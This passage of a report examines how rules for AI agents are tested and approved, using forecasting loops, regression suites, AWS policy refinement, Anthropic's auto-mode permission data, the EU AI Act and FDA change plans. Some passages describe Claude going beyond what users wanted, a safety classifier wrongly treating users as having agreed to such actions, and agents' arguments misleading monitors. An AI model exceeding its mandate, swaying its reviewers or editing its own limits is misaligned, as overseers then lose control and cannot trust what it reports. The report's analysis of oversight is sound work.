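Keeping every rule lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while the full loop raised it by 5.3. In this loop, once the outcome is known, one language model compares forecasts made with and without the rules. Another adds the result to a permanent log for each rule and proposes new rules. A third deactivates rules whose logs consistently show bad results, and writes guidance on which rule takes priority when rules conflict and when to ignore them all.

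The program never deletes a rule or its log. Cui and colleagues want to be able to recover a rule if earlier market conditions return, and to avoid proposing a failed rule again. They criticize programs that rewrite a rule in place, because the old evidence no longer applies to the new wording.

The loss from keeping every rule is a useful warning, but the gain from the loop is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that share prices mostly rose in the years they studied, so a forecaster that always predicted a rise might have done well. The paper does not report how such a forecaster would have scored. Three of the six strategies the loop produced are about prices recovering or stabilizing after a fall, which would encourage the model to predict rises. The experiment also covers only five companies whose shares tend to move together, so its hundreds of forecasts amount to far fewer independent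 trials. Because the loop deactivates rules, keeps evidence and resolves conflicts, it is also unclear which of these helped most.

Programs can also remove rules too readily. In Tao and colleagues' legal search experiment, the agent decided seven times independently whether to remove a rule. If most of the answers were yes, it then chose a rule to remove seven times, and removed one only if it had chosen that rule more than half the time. Tao and colleagues intended this voting to prevent the random loss of good rules, but it does not prevent a mistake that the model makes every time.

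### What each test can show

No single test covers all five problems. These are the main options:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases, split by task | whether the rule works on unfamiliar tasks | later changes, and false alarms if the cases include few ordinary actions |
| Held-out cases, split by time | whether the rule works on what happened next | changes after the test period |
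| Regression suite | whether old successes still succeed | anything outside the suite |
| Conflict check | whether two rules demand opposite decisions | rules that are consistent but wrong |
| Replay with and without the rule | whether the rule changes the result in one situation | other situations, and how often this one arises |
| Silent trial on live traffic | how often the rule would fire in real use | how agents and users would react to it |
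| Staged release with an expiry date | how the rule affects real work | rare harm |

Splitting cases by task into a drafting set and a test set is the basic protection against rules that fit accidental details or score well by luck. It works only if the drafting program has not used the test cases, and AutoSpec's headline scores appear to come from traces it had already used. Nearly identical cases also have to stay in the same set. If one user reports the same problem five times and three of the reports go into the test set, the test partly measures how well a rule fits the reports it was drafted from.

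A split by time is closer to actual use, since a deployed rule applies only to later cases. Cheng and colleagues let each lesson affect only later tasks, but those tasks came from fixed benchmarks, so they did not reflect any real change in users or tools. When a language model drafts rules from historical data, its training data may also include the outcomes. Cui and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained long after 2017, so its training data may have included how the five companies' shares performed in the test year.

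Regression suites protect work that already succeeds. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, had a program revise an agent's harness as it moved through four sets of questions. For each earlier set, they kept 80 questions as a regression suite. The program could adopt a change only if it improved results on the current set and broke no more than a fixed number of old successes:

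| Old successes a change could break | Final accuracy | Average loss on earlier sets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 |

Some forgetting occurred even with a limit of zero, because 80 questions can't represent all the others. The agent answered only about 28% of one set correctly, so perhaps 22 of its 80 stored questions were successes that a change could break. If the stored questions were a random sample, then by the rule of three, a change that broke none of those 22 could still have broken 13% of the agent's correct answers in that set.

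A strict limit can also block useful changes. In another experiment with a newer model, final accuracy on the same four sets was 70.65% with a limit of zero and 76.10% with no limit, with little forgetting in either case. Kang and colleagues count every broken success equally, but for safety rules it would make more sense to allow no regressions on cases that involve irreversible harm and a few on cases where the agent asks an unnecessary question.

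If the rules are executable, as in VEPA, conflict checks take little effort, and a team can run one before every change. But these checks can't directly detect any of the five problems.

Replay is the most direct way to find rules that a newer model no longer needs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests automating it with a program that replays each old failure without its rule after every model upgrade, then archives prose rules that no longer change the result. At that study's price of about 12 cents a run, a team could test each of 39 rules with 30 runs that include it and 30 that don't for roughly $280. The team should remove rules one at a time and repeat the tests after each removal, in case two rules overlap.

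A silent trial is the best way to measure false alarms. The rule runs on real actions and logs those it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. In the base-rate example, 10,000 actions would produce about 100 flags, enough to show that the rule is too broad. But only about one of the 10,000 actions would be harmful, so the trial would show very little about missed cases. It also leaves users unprotected while it runs, so a team dealing with a serious hazard may need a cruder block in the meantime.

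Silent trials work well for guardrails but not for prose rules, which have an effect only when the model reads them. If a team ran a second copy of the agent with the rule in its prompt, on a copy of the user's files, the two agents would soon take different actions, and their later decisions would no longer be comparable.

In a staged release, the rule takes effect for a small, randomly chosen group of users, and the team extends it to more people if the results are good. This can reveal reactions that a silent trial can't, such as agents finding another route to the same harmful result or users giving up on a task. But it is a slow way to measure rare harm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and each group takes 30,000 actions, the team would expect three harmful actions without the rule and almost none with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

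An expiry date addresses the problem that enforcement creates, because it prompts a review even if no new evidence arrives. The rule lapses on that date unless someone retests and renews it. This is a sensible default for prose rules about habits that newer models may not have. A guardrail against irreversible harm would be safer if it stayed active until the retest was complete, since a forgotten date could otherwise remove the protection.

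## Who should approve a proposed rule

Tests can show which decisions a rule would change, but someone still has to judge whether those changes are good. The systems in earlier sections handle this differently. VEPA activates a rule automatically once enough labels support it, programmers review each line of a shared rule file, and OpenAI's staff approve changes to the Model Spec, sometimes after surveying the public.

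### A rule that ends the complaints

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building products on AI models, includes a guardrail that translates a model's answer into formal logic and checks it against a company's policy. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that revises the logical rules when they fail the company's tests. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

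A longer post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, demonstrates the tool on an HR assistant. The assistant told a part-time employee with eight months' service that they qualified for parental leave. The company expected the guardrail to reject this answer, but the only relevant rule required six months' service and did not exclude part-time staff. AWS suggests giving the tool this feedback: "Add a rule that explicitly makes part-time employees ineligible for parental leave."

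That works if the company excludes all part-time staff. Suppose instead that its leave document excludes only people who work fewer than 20 hours a week, and that managers have sent in 15 complaints, all about people below that limit. The new rule would fix all 15 cases, but the assistant would also wrongly tell someone who works 24 hours a week that they don't qualify. Most people in that position would believe the answer and have no reason to report it, so the complaints would stop and the rule would look successful.

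### Six possible approvers

The table shows what each possible approver would have to go on in this invented case:

| Approver | Interests it mainly serves | Evidence about the leave rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate | people who file reports | 15 reports, all in favor |
| Individual user | the user's own | one wrong answer |
| Deploying company | the company's | the leave document and every past answer |
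| Developer | its own and its customers' | similar failures at other companies |
| Affected public | the people the rule applies to | their own hours and contracts |
| Regulator | the public's, as the law defines them | nothing, unless someone reports a problem |

An automatic gate applies the same standard to every proposal and is fast enough to stop a guardrail from repeating a known mistake within a day. But it can only count the evidence it receives. Fifteen consistent reports would satisfy both LiSA's gate and VEPA's, so either would activate the leave rule.

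Users should probably decide on rules that affect only their own work, because they know what they asked for. However, they also tend to choose rules that spare them interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. Rules can also affect other people. In the leave case, the users who complained were managers, but the rule would apply to their staff.

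The deploying company is the natural approver for most rules because it has the written policy, can see all its users' cases, and is responsible for the results. But its interests can differ from those of the people its agent serves. An employer saves money when staff don't take leave they are entitled to, and an airline saves money when passengers don't claim refunds. Even if neither intends any harm, each will notice a rule that is too generous sooner than one that is too strict.

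Developers see failures across many companies and can correct the model itself. They can also consider effects that no single user would notice, as OpenAI's reviewers did when they asked whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. But developers don't have each customer's leave document, and they have a commercial interest in rules that reduce complaints about their products.

The people affected by a rule often know facts that everyone else lacks. Anyone working 24 hours a week who had read the leave document could have spotted the mistake at once. But people can't review every rule that might affect them, and a vote wouldn't protect them if they were a minority, as with the minority-language posts under IRON. Telling them that a rule had decided their case and giving them a way to challenge it would probably help them more. If the assistant cited the rule and linked to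 the leave document, an employee it had wrongly refused might well object.

A regulator is independent of the company and can require it to report harm. It can also compare incidents at competing companies that would never share their records with each other. But no regulator could read the daily rule changes of thousands of agents, and many agents do nothing that the law singles out for oversight. A regulator can more realistically approve a procedure for making changes, as US medical device law now allows.

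### How well people check what they approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

These percentages alone don't show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers compared each tester's decision with that of auto mode's classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

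| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

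The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own classifier, which it had earlier found to miss 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

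Approving a rule differs from approving a command because people do it less often and the effects last longer. The nearest comparison in Anthropic's data may be the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users reject 39% of these, so they evidently read at least some of them. But they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and the data don't show how many bad plans they accept. If rules resemble plans, human approval could be a real check, but probably not if a program asked someone to approve 50 small rule changes a day.

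### Three working arrangements

The team that Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty describe changes its rule file through pull requests, which let others review a proposed change before it takes effect. The engineer who receives a review comment judges whether the mistake could recur and deserves a rule, and the team settles conflicts between rules during review. This spreads responsibility among people who understand the code, but it depends on how closely they read. The rule about joining conditions with "and", which looks wrong as printed, got into the file despite this process.

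Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a system from Google Cloud that gives the decision to an expert in the subject who need not be a programmer. Their example is an agent that processes invoices:

1. The expert reviews a case and describes the mistake in ordinary language.
2. A language model drafts a rule, with conditions for when it applies and a correction to make.
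3. Ordinary code checks the rule's format, confirms that it matches the case under review, and looks for other matches in a sample of past cases.
4. If the rule matches other cases by mistake, the language model narrows it, for example by adding the vendor's name or a range of amounts. The program repeats the checks up to three times and warns the expert if unwanted matches remain.
5. The expert approves the rule or asks for a revision.

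After approval, the program backs up the old rules and records who approved the new one, when, and for which cases. The rule then corrects the agent's output without changing the agent, and the original output stays on file. Several people must approve changes to the agent's permanent logic or to the "constitution" that describes the business's rules.

A rule that replaced a correct total with a wrong one could pass all of the checks, so they do not guarantee a rule's correctness before the expert sees it, although Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues say they do. The narrowing step could also cause overfitting. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake with 20 vendors. If the program treats the other 19 as unwanted matches, it will add the first vendor's name to the rule and leave the mistake uncorrected for the rest. The paper does not report how often experts approve bad rules.

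Amazon's tool does more of the work before involving a person. It drafts a change, simulates the effect on the company's saved tests, and revises the draft until it has a proposal. A review screen then lists the changed rules and the result of every test before and after, and the user accepts or discards the whole proposal. AWS describes the tool as having "suggestion authority" and the user as having "commit authority". However, customers can also run the tool from their own programs, which can fetch a proposal and submit it as the new policy, so a company could write a script that accepts every proposal.

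AWS advises that users can confidently accept a proposed change if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. But the tool has already used those tests to shape its proposal, so they are not held-out tests. The demonstration has only four tests, and the leave mistake would go unnoticed if none of them involved someone who works 24 hours a week. AWS's separate "fidelity report" is more likely to expose the mistake because it links each rule to the statements in the source document that support it. AWS recommends running this report after accepting a change, but it would be more useful to a reviewer beforehand.

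### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer should start with the incidents themselves, including the traces and the number of people behind them. The reviewer should then look at the cases whose outcome would change, including ordinary ones that nobody complained about. Suppose 100 part-time employees asked about parental leave last year, and the new rule would change 85 answers from yes to no. The 15 complaints account for only some of those changes, so the reviewer has good reason to check the leave document. Breaking the count down by working hours would make the problem clearer.

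Showing the reviewer rejected alternatives helps because a rule can seem reasonable until the reviewer compares it with a narrower one. "Exclude anyone who works fewer than 20 hours a week" fixes the same 15 complaints as "exclude part-time employees". Amazon's review screen shows only the final proposal, so a user might never learn that another rule would have passed the same tests.

Reviewers should probably read the drafting model's argument for its rule last. Anthropic hides Claude's messages from the auto mode classifier so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages along with the results of Claude's tool calls, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went too far. A fluent explanation could mislead a human reviewer in the same way.

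Finally, the reviewer needs a way to reverse the change. Agent Gym keeps backups and lets staff switch off a rule without deleting it. That restores the old rules, but it doesn't help anyone already refused under the new one. To contact those people, the company needs a list of the decisions the rule affected.

### Matching the approver to the change

Careful review is scarce, so it makes sense to save it for the changes that could do the most damage. A company might approve stricter rules quickly and examine looser ones closely. It might also distinguish changes it can reverse from those it can't, local changes from global ones, and questions of fact from questions of value.

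The leave rule shows how this can fail. It would get the lightest review on all four counts because it is stricter than what it replaces, the company can delete it at any time, it applies to one employer, and it seems to state a fact about company policy.

Treating stricter rules as safe assumes that a wrongful refusal does little harm. This is often true when a coding agent has to ask before deleting a folder, because the user sees the question and can answer it, but not when the person doesn't know that the refusal was wrong. Some rules also can't be classed as either stricter or looser. For example, a rule requiring the assistant to tell managers whenever an employee mentions an illness might protect some people and expose others.

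Reversing a rule doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. If a rule led a parent to go back to work early, reversing it won't give them back those months with the baby. Also, a rule is local only if its effects are local. A user can reasonably approve a rule for an agent that edits their own notes, but shouldn't be the only one to approve it if the agent also sends messages to customers.

Distinguishing facts from values helps in deciding whom to ask. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty report that their team resolved its conflict about disposing of HTTP clients by establishing which behavior was correct for the framework, which didn't depend on anyone's preferences. A technical manual can't settle whether an airline's insurance should cover a work conflict, so the airline has to decide. The leave rule does depend on a fact, but someone still has to look it up.

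The leave rule also suggests a question that matters at least as much as these four. If the rule is wrong, will the people it harms notice, and can they report it? If not, the company has to go looking for them, for example by replaying ordinary cases or contacting some of the people the agent refused. A workable division of approval might look like this:

| Proposed change | Approver | Condition |
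|---|---|---|
| Rule for one user's own work | that user | no effect on other people |
| Emergency block after serious harm | automatic gate | expires within days unless a person renews it |
| Lasting restriction on customers or staff | deploying company | someone checks ordinary cases and contacts some of the people refused |
| Weaker protection against irreversible harm | two people at the company | at least one has no stake in faster work |
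| Choice of values that affects all users | developer | public comment on the exact wording, with published reasons |
| Change to a regulated product | regulator | review of the change, or of a plan that covers it |

The agent should not be able to approve changes to its own limits. Auto mode's default rules block Claude from modifying its own permission settings, and Anthropic lets organizations add prohibitions that their users can't override.

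### What the law requires

The EU AI Act gives regulators a role mainly after something has gone wrong. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

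The reporting duty in Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and some employment decisions. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before the classification rules start. The Act generally applies to systems already on the market on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterward. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

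Ordinary coding agents and airline chatbots are unlikely to count as high-risk. A personnel assistant might, depending on what it decides. Even if it did, nobody would report that it had wrongly refused employees until someone discovered the mistake.

Article 73 could also complicate automatic rule changes. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. But before informing the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A program that investigated failures by rewriting its own rules every night could easily break this requirement. Keeping an exact copy of the old rules and traces would make the causes easier to establish, but the provider should probably also pause updates until it has informed the authorities.

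Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Whether a new behavioral rule counts depends on what it does and what the provider planned.

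The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance, but only for medical devices. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, covers AI-enabled devices whether people make the updates or software makes them automatically. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
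- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results each change must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changing a device along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A significant change outside the plan, or one that doesn't follow its protocol, will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan can also make it illegal to sell the device. The FDA's guidance on these plans is not binding, but it builds on a 2022 law that allows them.

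FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, that the label tell users the device has such a plan, and that public summaries describe the planned changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Outsiders can then examine the procedure, even though they don't see each update in advance.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a patient monitor to adjust its own alarm thresholds. The FDA could authorize adjustments within a stated range in advance, provided that the monitor misses no more emergencies than before when tested on data from new hospitals. If a drafting program later proposed silencing certain alarms while patients sleep, that rule would fall outside the authorization and probably need a new application. Advance approval therefore suits adjustments that a manufacturer can describe beforehand, but it is much less useful for a program meant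 to propose rules that nobody anticipated.

Companies outside medicine could adopt the same method voluntarily. For example, a company could let a program add newly discovered deletion commands to a guardrail that asks for confirmation, as long as false alarms on a stored set of ordinary tasks stay below a fixed limit. A person would still have to approve any exception that allowed a deletion without confirmation.
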